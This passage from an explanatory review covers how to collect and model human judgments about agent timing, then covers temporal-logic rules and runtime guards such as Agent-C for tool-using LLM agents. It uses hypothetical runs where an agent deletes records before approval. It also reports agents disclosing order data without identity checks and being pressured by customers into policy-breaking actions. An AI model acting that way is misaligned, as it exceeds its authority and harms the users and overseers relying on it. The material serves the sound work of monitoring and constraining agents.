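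It is safer to exclude people for failing questions whose answers do not depend on the hypothesis. Someone who says run T included an approval has not read the log, whatever they think about delays. The project should fix the exclusion rule in advance, pay people for honest work even if their answers are excluded, and report the results with and without those answers. *No Evidence of Moderated Impulsivity Following Administration of the IMPase Inhibitor Ebselen* made this comparison for eight participants with irregular answers, found that leaving them out barely changed the results, and kept them. *Beyond Systematic and Unsystematic Responding* suggests a statistical model that sorts people by response pattern, so a project could keep people who do not mind waiting as a separate type.

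### Whether people's views on delay last

Research on delayed rewards also gives some idea of how stable preferences about timing are. In *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, people completed the same tasks three times, and the correlations between their delay results ranged from 0.52 to 0.59. *Introducing conjoint analysis method into delayed lotteries studies* repeated three choices between delayed and uncertain payments, and agreement between people's answers, measured by kappa, was 0.62, 0.67 and 0.34.

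Time preferences seem to be more stable in groups than in individuals. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger followed about 1,400 people over two years, using choices with real money. The overall pattern of choices did not change, and individual correlations were high by the standards of the field, but some people's preferences were unstable. A company can therefore be more confident in a time limit based on many raters than in one tailored to a single manager who answered once.

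The form of the question may matter too. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people answered by choosing either a length of time or an amount of money. The time answers correlated at 0.71 between the study's two phases, and the money answers at 0.42. (The paper's text gives 0.66 and 0.41, but its table lists those figures for comparisons between the two kinds of answer within a single phase.) This modestly supports asking raters directly how many minutes they would accept.

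Stable answers can still predict behaviour poorly. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) found that the tests had decent reliability both immediately and after a month among 181 online participants, but failed to predict behaviour related to self-control. All these studies also concern people's own rewards, so a project should repeat some of its own questions after a few days or weeks. It should report both the correlation and the change in the average, because if everyone became ten minutes more tolerant, the correlation would still be perfect.

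### Unable to see a delay or indifferent to it

When raters split 50–50 between two runs that differ in delay, they may not have noticed the difference, or they may not have minded it. To find out which, researchers can vary the size of the delay and ask raters which run in each pair had the longer wait and which run was better. Plotting the answers against the size of the delay gives one curve for each question.

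The last three columns of the table give the chance that each kind of rater chooses a run with a 10-minute wait over one with a longer wait, when the recordings have no clock. These figures assume the same 30% scatter as the earlier comparison of 10- and 11-minute waits, and that raters guess when they have no preference.

| Longer wait | Correctly says which was longer | Minds every minute | Minds only waits over 30 minutes | Never minds |
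|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 59% | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 82% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 93% | 93% | 52% | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 99% | 99% | 90% | 50% |

At 11 minutes, the three kinds of rater are almost impossible to tell apart. At 20 minutes, most people can tell which wait was longer, so a rater who still has no preference is probably indifferent to a delay of that size. Printing the clock times should raise every value in the second column to nearly 100%. If part of the preference curve is still flat after that, it is probably not because raters failed to notice the difference.

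A flat group curve can mean that raters are indifferent to delay, or that half prefer a quick agent and half see a long wait as a sign of care. Repeating pairs will separate these cases, because indifferent raters match their earlier answers only about half the time, while raters with a preference keep giving the same answer. To estimate a curve for each rater, a project could use five delays with eight comparisons each, or 40 comparisons per person.

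### Finding the cause of low agreement

Low agreement often has more than one cause. Modgil's raters flagged few steps, but they also used the labels differently. For the same late stretch of the run, one mostly asked the agent to clarify, another asked it to reflect, and the third split the flags between pausing and reflecting. When annotators disagreed in *TurnBench* (2026), a set of spoken conversations, they usually agreed on when someone spoke but not on whether to call it an interruption. Calculating agreement separately for the time and the label shows which needs work.

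| Cause | Typical sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen difference | Raters cannot say which wait was longer | Ask again with the clock times printed | Improve the display and collect new answers |
| Unclear rubric | Raters are consistent but describe the question differently | Have them explain a few answers | Rewrite the rubric and relabel |
| Real disagreement | Raters understand the question alike and repeat their own answers, but differ from each other | Compare repeated answers within and between raters | Report the spread or separate groups instead of one average |
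| No settled opinion | Raters often reverse their own answers | Repeat pairs after a few days | Treat the pair as a near-tie |
| Rare labels | Raw agreement is high but kappa is low | Count how many flags have a partner | Label more traces that are likely to contain the event |

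## Fitting a reward or score to judgments about time

Once raters' answers are reliable enough, a team can fit a reward model to them and use it to score new runs or train an agent. But the model can only learn preferences it can represent. Even if nearly every rater prefers run W to run X, the most common kind of reward model may predict an even split, however many answers the team collects.

### Why a sum of rewards misses order

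Most reward models fitted to comparisons of trajectories rely on the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards of the steps. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two partial returns, d = R_A − R_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

If A and B have equal returns, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. The probability rises to 73% if A's return is higher by 1 and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

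The reward for a step depends on the action and on the state, which is whatever the model knows about the situation at that moment. Suppose the state records nothing about earlier events. Run W consists of the backup (b), the request (q), the manager's approval (m), the deletion (d) and the notice (n). Run X contains the same steps with the deletion moved forward:

R_W = r(b) + r(q) + r(m) + r(d) + r(n)

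R_X = r(b) + r(d) + r(q) + r(m) + r(n).

The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so the two returns are equal whatever rewards the model assigns. The predicted preference is 1 / (1 + e⁰), or 50%. The same is true of any two trajectories made of the same state-action pairs.

Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of misfit, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each choice a rater made. On this pair the loss stays at ln 2, or 0.69, however much data is collected. If 90% of raters choose W, a model that predicted 90% would have a loss of 0.33.

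The tie disappears if the state records the relevant history, in this case whether the manager has approved. The deletion is then "delete with approval" in W and "delete without approval" in X, and the model can give them different rewards. A reward difference of 2.2 produces a 90% preference. Run V, which only swaps the backup and the request, still ties with W because neither step depends on the approval.

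However, someone has to decide which history to record. A record of whether each of 20 events has happened has about a million possible values, most of which would never appear in the training data. It also omits how long ago each event happened, so runs W, Y, Z, S and U all get the same score unless the model also has clock times.

### What a discount factor can express

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 40 steps later is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67. If nothing else differs, the run that earns the reward immediately scores 0.33 higher, and the predicted preference for it is 58%. People discount less regularly than this, but even if they didn't, a discount factor would be a poor model of their timing judgments.

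One problem is that the discount factor is usually applied at each step. An agent that checks its inbox 40 times loses a third of the later reward, while an agent that sleeps through the same wait in one step loses 1%. Discounting per minute fixes this, but the team must then choose when to start the clock. Suppose each of the five events in runs W and Z earns 1, and the factor is 0.99 per minute. If the clock starts at 15:52 for both runs, Z gains from finishing its backup earlier, and the model predicts that only 42% of raters will prefer W. If the clock starts when each run's backup finishes, it predicts 76%.

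Discounting breaks the tie between W and X, but it doesn't capture the actual constraint, which is that deletion must follow approval. Deletion is the fourth step in W and the second in X, while the request and the approval each come one step later in X. With a factor of 0.99 per step, these shifts change the returns only slightly. To predict a 90% preference for W through the deletion alone, deletion would need a reward of about −112, and an agent trained on that reward would avoid deleting anything. The request and the approval could instead get rewards of about 112 each, but then the agent might keep asking for approval it already had.

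A deadline is impossible to express this way. If a reward arrives at time t, a further delay of h reduces its value by

γᵗ − γᵗ⁺ʰ = γᵗ × (1 − γʰ),

where γ is the discount factor. This loss shrinks as t grows, so a given delay always costs most at the beginning. A deadline requires the opposite pattern, with little or no loss until 17:00 and then a sudden one.

If 90% of raters prefer a notice sent at 16:59 to one sent at 17:01, a model that discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per minute from 16:30 must assign the notice a reward of about 148 to match that preference. The model then predicts that 92% of raters will prefer 16:50 to 16:52, although both are comfortably on time. Changing the discount factor does not help, because the earlier pair always has the larger gap in discounted reward.

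### Separate terms for order, deadline and delay

A better approach is to give the model a separate term for each kind of fault and let raters' choices determine the weights. For the customer-table job, the score could be

R = R₀ − a × early deletion − b × missed deadline − c × excess wait.

R₀ covers everything else about the run. Early deletion is 1 if the agent deletes before approval and 0 otherwise. Missed deadline is 1 if the agent misses the deadline and 0 otherwise. Excess wait is the number of minutes beyond 15 that pass between the backup and the request.

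We estimate the weights from the timing-only pairs. Suppose 90% of raters prefer U to X, 70% prefer W to S, and 60% prefer W to Z. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for d in the first pair gives ln(0.9/0.1), so a is about 2.2. The same calculation for the second pair gives a b of about 0.85. Run Z exceeds the limit by 25 minutes, so c is ln(0.6/0.4)/25, or about 0.016 per minute. With these weights, deleting before approval is as bad as about 135 minutes of excess waiting.

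That exchange rate may be unreliable because the model treats widespread agreement as a large difference in quality. If every rater slightly preferred U, the best-fitting value of a would grow without limit, even though nobody minded the fault much. Matching questions, in which raters say how long a wait would be as bad as another fault, are a useful check on the weights.

The team also has to think of the terms in advance. A model that reads the whole sequence could instead learn them from the data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), describe one such proposal, by Kim and colleagues (2023), as a weighted sum of rewards that can depend on earlier steps. A language model that scores a complete trace could also take order and clock times into account.

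This flexibility does not guarantee that the model will learn about timing. If late runs in the training data also tend to contain more errors, the model can predict most choices by penalising errors alone. Timing-only pairs remove that shortcut. The team should hold some of them out of training and check that the model separates U from X but not W from V.

### Judging the decision rather than the result

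Raters may also consider things that a sum of rewards leaves out, such as how well placed the agent is at the end of a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)],

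where R is the partial return of the clip and V is the highest total reward the agent could still obtain from a given state.

A van is five moves from its destination and gets a reward of −1 for every move. In one clip it drives two moves towards the destination, and in another, two moves away. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the first clip ends three moves from the destination and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. The second ends seven moves away and has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first.

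Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid after learning what each move, coin, roadblock and crash was worth in dollars. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%, so regret's advantage is real but modest. The result applies to people who understood the game well, because Knox and colleagues excluded 93 of their 143 recruits for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a crash to no crash.

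Their first round of data collection had a problem that matters for any project on delay. Both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the van finished, so adding a constant to the reward of every move changes both returns equally and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The labels therefore could not be used to tell whether a move cost money or earned it. An agent that pays for each move heads for the destination, while one that earns money from each move avoids it and drives around indefinitely. With only these data, the partial-return model always produced behaviour worse than random moves.

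Knox and colleagues then added pairs of clips in which one finished earlier than the other or only one finished. With the full set of choices, both models led to near-optimal driving. A team that wants to learn how much to penalize time needs to compare runs of different lengths.

For whole runs such as W and X, the regret model becomes the partial-return model if both runs start in the same state, run to completion and have predictable transitions, because V cancels out. The two models differ when the agent takes a risk. Suppose the manager refuses one request in ten, and having already deleted the records then carries a penalty of 50. The early deletion in X has an expected penalty of 5, which the general version of regret counts against the agent even though the manager approved. The partial return of X doesn't include this penalty if the reward function penalises only an actual refusal.

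The two models correspond to judging the deletion when it happened and judging it after the approval. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and the interface. Their experiment could not show which kind of judgment people made, because the van's moves had predictable results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Without special instructions, raters' choices matched decision quality 65.9% of the time and a measure that includes luck 67.8% of the time. With ten people in that group, the difference is weak evidence of which kind of judgment people prefer.

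Regret has another weakness, which is that it assumes raters know what the best action would have been. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return instead:

R + V(end).

Here V is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong and which the model learns separately from the rewards. For example, a rater might favour moving left because they think a robot leaving the left side of a grid will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. A regret model based on the true layout would assign reward to the left side itself, whereas the bootstrapped model can account for the choice with a mistaken belief.

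Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions about how preferences over clips relate to preferences over complete futures, the learned rewards reflect the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong. Their experiments used only simulated people. Two of these simulated people shared a goal but disagreed about whether their grid environment wrapped around, and the method recovered the same rewards from both. Even on a grid of 25 squares, the method needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is far more comparisons than most projects could collect from people.

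Learning was faster when both trajectories ended in the same state, because the estimates of the future then cancel out. Complete recordings of W and X end in the same state, so the extra term adds nothing when a team compares them. The term matters if the team stops both logs at 16:32 so that raters judge without hindsight. At that point, the agent in W has just asked for approval, while the agent in X has deleted the records without asking, so raters will expect the two logs to continue differently.

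### Fitting the raters to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people judge so that their choices fit the model. They used the same delivery game, taught everyone the rewards, and randomly assigned people to groups. Some raters saw the partial return or regret of each path on the screen. Others learned to calculate it and practised with feedback. A third set of groups differed only in the question they were asked. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

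The table shows how often people chose the path the target model favoured, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
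| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

Showing people the number had a large effect, but this is impossible in a real project because the rewards are not yet known. Training also worked well within one game, but training in regret had no effect in the new game. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in partial return. Control groups also already matched regret more often, which left less room for improvement.

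The new question moved people about 10 points towards partial return but didn't move them towards regret. The 10-point shift is uncertain because only nine people gave the 437 answers in that group, and the significance tests treat every answer as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 437 answers would carry about as much information as 40 independent ones.

A closer match also did not always produce a better reward model. People trained in partial return made choices that fitted that model much better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses of the partial-return model itself, including that it cannot determine whether a move costs or earns money when clips have equal lengths.

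A more basic objection applies to training raters for timing judgments. Participants in these experiments already knew what everything was worth and only had to apply those values. If a project teaches raters that each minute of waiting subtracts one point, their answers will show how well they learned that rule, not how much they mind waiting. Changing the question carries less of this risk. By asking "Which agent made the better decision, given what it knew at the time?", a project can specify the kind of judgment it wants without supplying the answer.

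### Which parts of a run to compare

Comparing clips instead of whole runs saves raters time and makes it easier to link a choice to particular steps. Christiano and colleagues popularised the partial-return model in 2017 with experiments that compared clips. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the rewards learned in those experiments reflected what people expected to happen next as well as what happened in the clip. For instance, a chess player may favour a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, and the model may then reward capturing queens for its own sake.

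A clip used to judge timing has to be long enough to contain both events being compared. A clip of run X that ends at 16:35 shows the deletion but not the request that should have come before it, so the rater cannot tell whether the agent asked too late or never asked.

At the other extreme, a model may treat each clip as a single step. The best-known projects that trained language models on human preferences did this, counting each answer as one step. Knox and colleagues point out that the discount factor then has no effect on the predicted preferences, because the only reward in the clip arrives immediately. We therefore can't estimate how much people discount later rewards from such comparisons, however many we collect.

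The clips should also come from comparable parts of the task. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of 20-step clips of a robot opening a window and asked which was more useful for the task. People tended to choose the later clip. A choice between a clip of the robot reaching for the handle and one of it pulling the handle therefore mainly reflects which clip is closer to completion, rather than how well the robot performed either action.

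STAIR selects pairs of clips that appear to come from the same stage, without requiring anyone to define the stages. It learns a "temporal distance" between states, which is small when the robot's current behaviour readily leads from one state to the other. For each possible pair, it averages the four distances between an end of one clip and an end of the other. It then favours pairs that have a small average distance and on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

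On a door-opening task with 2,000 comparisons, robots trained with STAIR succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 29% for PEBBLE, an earlier method. With 5,000 comparisons, the success rates were 100% and 86%. A program that knew the true rewards made all these comparisons, so the results show that same-stage pairs carry more information but don't show whether people find them easier to judge. In a separate test, people judged STAIR's pairs to be from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's.

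However, matching by stage could hide an ordering fault. If a system pairs the deletion in W with the deletion in X, the two clips may look identical. An agent project should therefore include in each clip the earlier events that the action depends on, or at least list them beside it. It should also keep some comparisons of whole runs, since no single stage shows that the stages came in the wrong order.

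### Scores that assume sooner is better

A team that only wants to rank agents may not need raters to establish that finishing sooner is better, other things being equal. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) builds this assumption into three measures. All three use time-to-return, the first moment at which a run reaches a given share of the available credit. If the run never reaches that share, the time is infinite.

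Lexicographic return finds the highest level of credit that two runs reached at different times, and ranks the run that got there first higher. Return-paired preference compares the times at every level and weights each result by the amount of credit involved. Interval-paired preference compares how long each run took to get from one level to the next. None of the three needs a discount factor, because they use only which run was faster, not by how much.

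Diaz applied these measures to existing records of AI agents on tasks such as programming, office work and text adventures. When success was the only criterion, 74.9% of comparisons between two agents on the same task were ties. The three new measures reduced this to between 33.9% and 35.1%. The extra distinctions do not appear to be just noise. When Diaz compared runs by the same model as if they came from different models, none of the measures showed a significant difference. In simple simulated tasks with a known correct ranking, the measures ordered 94% to 96% of pairs correctly, compared with 12.8% for success alone.

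Diaz also gives an example of how separate averages for success and speed can mislead.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 1 step | B |
| 2 | 11 steps | 10 steps | B |
| 3 | 11 steps | 10 steps | B |
| 4 | 11 steps | 10 steps | B |
| 5 | 1 step | Failed | A |
| Average of successful runs | 7.2 steps | 7.75 steps | |

Agent A had a success rate of 100% against B's 80%, and a lower average time. But B was faster on four of the five tasks, and its average is higher only because it leaves out the easy task that B failed and A finished in one step. This is a good argument for comparing agents task by task, but a weaker one for choosing B, since many people would gladly wait one more step on each of four tasks to avoid a failure on the fifth.

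The measures also do poorly on the customer-table runs. Suppose each of the five events earns a fifth of the credit and the clock starts at 15:50.

| Pair | Lexicographic return | Return-paired preference | Interval-paired preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| W and Y | W | W | W |
| W and Z | Z | Z | Tie |

W and X tie because their events happen at the same five times, and the measures do not depend on which event happened at which time. Z beats W on two measures because its backup finished earlier, and the 40-minute wait that followed is not penalised. Diaz acknowledges that the measures depend on whether partial credit reflects real progress, and that sooner is not better in every domain. The reduction in ties is therefore useful only where raters would agree that the faster run should win.

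Some actions can also come too early. For these, a team can use a score that falls steadily on both sides of the best moment, a shape that fitted Zhao and colleagues' ratings of spoken guidance well. A simple version is

(t − e) / (b − e) before the best moment and (l − t) / (l − b) after it,

where t is the time of the action, b is the best moment, and e and l are the earliest and latest acceptable ones. If a reminder is acceptable from 16:30 to 17:00 and best at 16:40, it scores 0.5 at both 16:35 and 16:50. Being early costs twice as much per minute as being late, which a discount factor could not express. Real opinions may not fall in a straight line, so a team should ask raters to score several moments inside the window and fit the slopes to their answers. It should also score moments just outside the window, in case opinion drops abruptly at a deadline.

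### Learning from the moment of a correction

People also reveal their views on timing when they interrupt an agent, and a team can collect these interruptions without asking anyone to compare two runs. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns both the timing and the content of each correction into preferences. The data are 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

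The content of a correction gives the more obvious preference, that the person's new path is better than the one the robot was about to follow. To use the moment, Wang and Fitzgerald assume that people step in after their opinion of the robot has been falling. Each instant before the correction is then better than the next:

V(1) > V(2) > … > V(correction).

A variant lets the value rise to a peak before it falls, since a robot may start well and then go wrong. Wang and Fitzgerald fitted a value function to each kind of preference and tested how well each function could infer where the person wanted the object to go and predict how soon the person would intervene.

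Paths from the corrections were particularly good for inferring the goal, while the falling values were best for predicting the intervention. With the best setting for weighting the training data, the average error was 0.94 seconds for falling values, 1.11 for the version with a peak, and 1.12 to 1.18 for those that used only the correction itself. A model that combined falling values with the corrected paths did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

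Wang and Fitzgerald also shuffled the order of the values before making the predictions. This significantly increased the error in five of six models, so the predictions depended on how the values changed over time and not only on how high or low they were. But this does not prove that people's opinions fell step by step. Wang and Fitzgerald trained the function to decline until the correction, and its inputs included the robot's progress through the task, so the values may have fallen partly because the robot was further along.

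The method could be useful for delays. If a supervisor interrupts the idle agent in run Z at 16:10, the team learns that the wait had become unacceptable by about then, allowing for the supervisor's reaction time. The team can infer less about the minutes before that, because the supervisor may have been content until 16:09 or may have been looking at something else. Similarly, a supervisor who never interrupts has not necessarily approved of the wait. So far, Wang and Fitzgerald have used the learned values only for prediction. The next test is whether a robot trained on them needs fewer corrections.

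## Writing ordering rules and deadlines directly

A company that already requires approval before deletion can write that rule as a formula and have a program check every log against it, rather than have raters rediscover the rule through hundreds of comparisons. Computer scientists have used temporal logic to write such rules since the late 1970s, and since late 2025 several research groups have adapted it to agents built on language models.

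### Rules about order

In linear temporal logic, a log is a sequence of steps, and statements can be about the current step, later steps, or all of them. The version for finite traces suits agents because every run ends. As before, the letters in the table stand for backup (b), request (q), approval (m), deletion (d) and notice (n). The sign ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and φ and ψ stand for any statement.

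| Operator | True at a step if | Example that is true at the start of run W |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | there is a next step and φ is true there | X q |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | F n |
| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬r, where r is a refusal |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬d U m |
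| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true to the end | ¬d W m |
| φ R ψ (release) | ψ stays true up to and including the first step where φ is true, or to the end | m R ¬d |

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) takes only the temporal operators next and until as basic and treats the others as shorthand. For example, F φ means "true until φ".

A precedence rule forbids one event until another has happened. "No deletion before approval" is ¬d W m. The rule uses weak until (W) because strong until (U) requires the approval to happen eventually. If the manager refuses and the agent deletes nothing, the agent has acted correctly but ¬d U m is false. A response rule requires one event to follow another. "Every deletion leads to a notice" is G(d → F n).

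Programs often check precedence by looking backwards. With O φ ("once") for "φ is true now or was true earlier", the approval rule becomes G(d → O m), which means the same as ¬d W m. Both versions have a loophole, because a single approval permits every later deletion, including deletions of other tables. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a logic with variables that can close it:

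G ∀x (delete(x) → O approved(x)).

The agent may now delete table x only if someone has approved the deletion of x.

### Rules with a clock

Metric temporal logic adds a time interval to each operator. "A notice within ten minutes of deletion" is

G(d → F[0,10] n).

The interval starts at the deletion. A clock deadline needs the recorded time of the notice instead:

F(n ∧ time ≤ 17:00),

where ∧ means "and". If the user made the request at 15:50, the team could also write F[0,70] n and count from there. But if the user asks at 16:06 the next day, the same formula permits a notice as late as 17:16.

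Intervals can also cover the past. G(d → O[0,60] m) requires an approval no more than an hour old. Kekatos and colleagues tested a similar rule, which allowed an agent to export data only if someone had consented in the previous 24 hours. Their program passed an export made 12 hours after consent, flagged one made after 48 hours, and passed one whose consent had been renewed ten hours earlier. They had to write the test logs themselves because none of the three security benchmarks they examined records real timestamps.

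A check that doesn't measure elapsed time can still find many faults. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a monitor with clock times found violations at six points in 18 simulated medical evacuations. A monitor that could express only the order of events found five of the six, missing the case in which every clearance was in place but too much time had passed.

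Signal temporal logic applies timed operators to quantities that vary over time, such as the number of people working in a table, which helps with deciding when to act. Suppose a rule requires that fewer than three people be using the customer table while the deletion runs. If the number peaks at one, the run satisfies the rule with a margin of 2, and if it peaks at five, the run breaks the rule with a margin of −2. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period and "eventually" takes the largest, so the result shows by how much a run passed or failed.

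### Four rules applied to four runs

Run Z breaks none of the rules so far, so the table adds a rule that the agent must request approval within 15 minutes of the backup.

| Rule | Run W | Run X | Run Y | Run Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deletion: ¬d W m | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Notice within 10 minutes of deletion: G(d → F[0,10] n) | Pass (5) | Fail (18) | Fail (21) | Pass (5) |
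| Notice by 17:00: F(n ∧ time ≤ 17:00) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Request within 15 minutes of backup: G(b → F[0,15] q) | Pass (2) | Pass (10) | Pass (2) | Fail (40) |

In run W, the backup at 16:30 starts the 15-minute limit, and the request at 16:32 meets it. The approval at 16:40 permanently satisfies the approval rule. The deletion at 16:45 starts the ten-minute limit, and the notice at 16:50 meets both that limit and the deadline.

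In run X, the second step is the deletion at 16:32. No approval has come by then, so the run breaks the approval rule, and no later event can change that. The deletion also starts the ten-minute limit, which expires at 16:42, after the request but before the approval. The notice at 16:50 misses that limit but meets the deadline.

Run Y matches run W up to the deletion at 16:45. The ten-minute limit expires at 16:55 and the deadline passes at 17:00, so the single notice at 17:06 breaks two rules. In run Z, the 15-minute limit expires at 16:07, and the agent stays idle for another 25 minutes.

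X and Y each break two rules, so counting violations would score a deletion without permission the same as a late notice. Written rules still need weights, which raters can provide.

### What a guard can stop

A guard is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It has access only to the log so far, so it must account for every way the run might continue. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses four verdicts for a rule in an unfinished run: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now, and violated for now.

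A guard can enforce the approval rule completely. When the agent in run X proposes the deletion at 16:32, the guard adds it to the log, finds that every continuation would break the rule, and refuses the call.

A guard can't enforce a response rule by refusing an action, because the agent breaks the rule by failing to act. G(d → F n) is provisionally violated as soon as the deletion happens, but a notice could still come later, so the violation is final only when the run ends. With a ten-minute limit, it becomes final after ten minutes without a notice. The guard can instead remind the agent, alert a person or send the notice itself.

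The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reminds the agent of every unmet obligation when the session ends. It can also require a specific action next and reject any other. "Next" means the agent's next action, however long it takes. The agent in run Z would satisfy such a rule, because requesting approval was its next action after the backup.

A guard that runs only when the agent proposes a call would also detect the wait in run Z too late, at 16:32. The guard needs its own timer to detect it at 16:07.

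### Other ways to write the same requirements

Most people would rather fill in a template than write formulas. Declare, a catalogue of rule patterns from the analysis of business logs, offers templates such as "precedence" and "response", and the rule writer supplies the event names. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) explains that each finite-trace formula has a matching automaton, a small machine that reads the log step by step and accepts or rejects it. The logic used for these formulas is less expressive than regular expressions, according to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020). A regular expression could, for instance, require an even number of inbox checks. But regular expressions have no direct way to write "not" or "and", which rule writers need constantly.

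A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. One for the customer table could start in the state "not approved" and move to "approved" when the manager agrees. A deletion earns −1 in the first state and +1 in the second, so W scores higher than X. The states record what has happened so far, which an ordinary sum of rewards does not. The machine has no clock, so a time limit requires an extra timer.

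A temporal constraint network sets a minimum and maximum time between pairs of events, and a program works out the other time limits these imply. Suppose the manager needs at least 8 minutes to approve, the deletion must come at least 5 minutes after approval, and the notice must come at least 5 minutes after the deletion. To send the notice by 17:00, the agent must request approval by 16:42. If it hasn't, the notice will be late, and a monitor can report this 18 minutes before the deadline.

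Some networks also include a preference score for each possible gap. A wait of up to 5 minutes might score 1, with the score falling to 0 at 15 minutes. A common method is to choose the schedule whose lowest score is highest, so that several short waits cannot make up for a very long one. Raters' acceptable windows could supply these preferences directly. However, the agent cannot control when the manager replies, so a plan that depends on an answer in exactly 8 minutes is fragile.

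### Checking each call as the model writes it

Agent-C is a system that prevents a language model from making a tool call that breaks a rule. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed it around predicates that name two calls and a condition on each. In simplified form:

- Before(delete, approve) means that every deletion needs an earlier approval. A run with no deletion passes.
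- After(delete, notify) means that every deletion needs a later notice.
- Seq(approve, delete) means that an approval followed by a deletion must actually occur. A run with no deletion fails.

The conditions can depend on how the two calls are connected or on the software's records. In one example, a customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a camera. The agent may look up her order only after finding her account by email, and only if the order belongs to that account. When the safeguard was instead a language model that judges compliance, the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who she was.

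An open model writes a tool's name and then its arguments, while Agent-C checks the type of each argument as it appears. When the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the log and passes the log and the rules to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true. The solver checks whether any continuation could still satisfy every rule. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C erases the call and the model tries again from that point. After too many failures, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read. A deletion without a notice passes this check because the notice may still come.

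Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal the probabilities this method needs, so for those models Agent-C waits for the whole response and asks again if the call breaks a rule. When Kamath and colleagues ran the small open model Qwen3-8B both ways on retail tasks, asking again completed fewer tasks than erasing and discarded more tokens per model call, about 257 compared with 18.

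The main tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of the tau-squared benchmark.

| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% and 100% | 77% and 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% and 100% | 42% and 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% and 100% | 71% and 74% |
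| GPT-5, airline | 71% and 100% | 38% and 43% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23% and 100% | 11% and 42% |

The design guarantees the 100% figures, because the solver enforces the rules that define success. They do not show that the rules captured everything in the written policy. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but a run counts as complete only if it also follows the rules, so some of the gain may come from runs that would previously have finished the task while breaking a rule. On 17 retail tasks in which the customer tried to make the agent break policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 5 without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C added 44% to the time per task.

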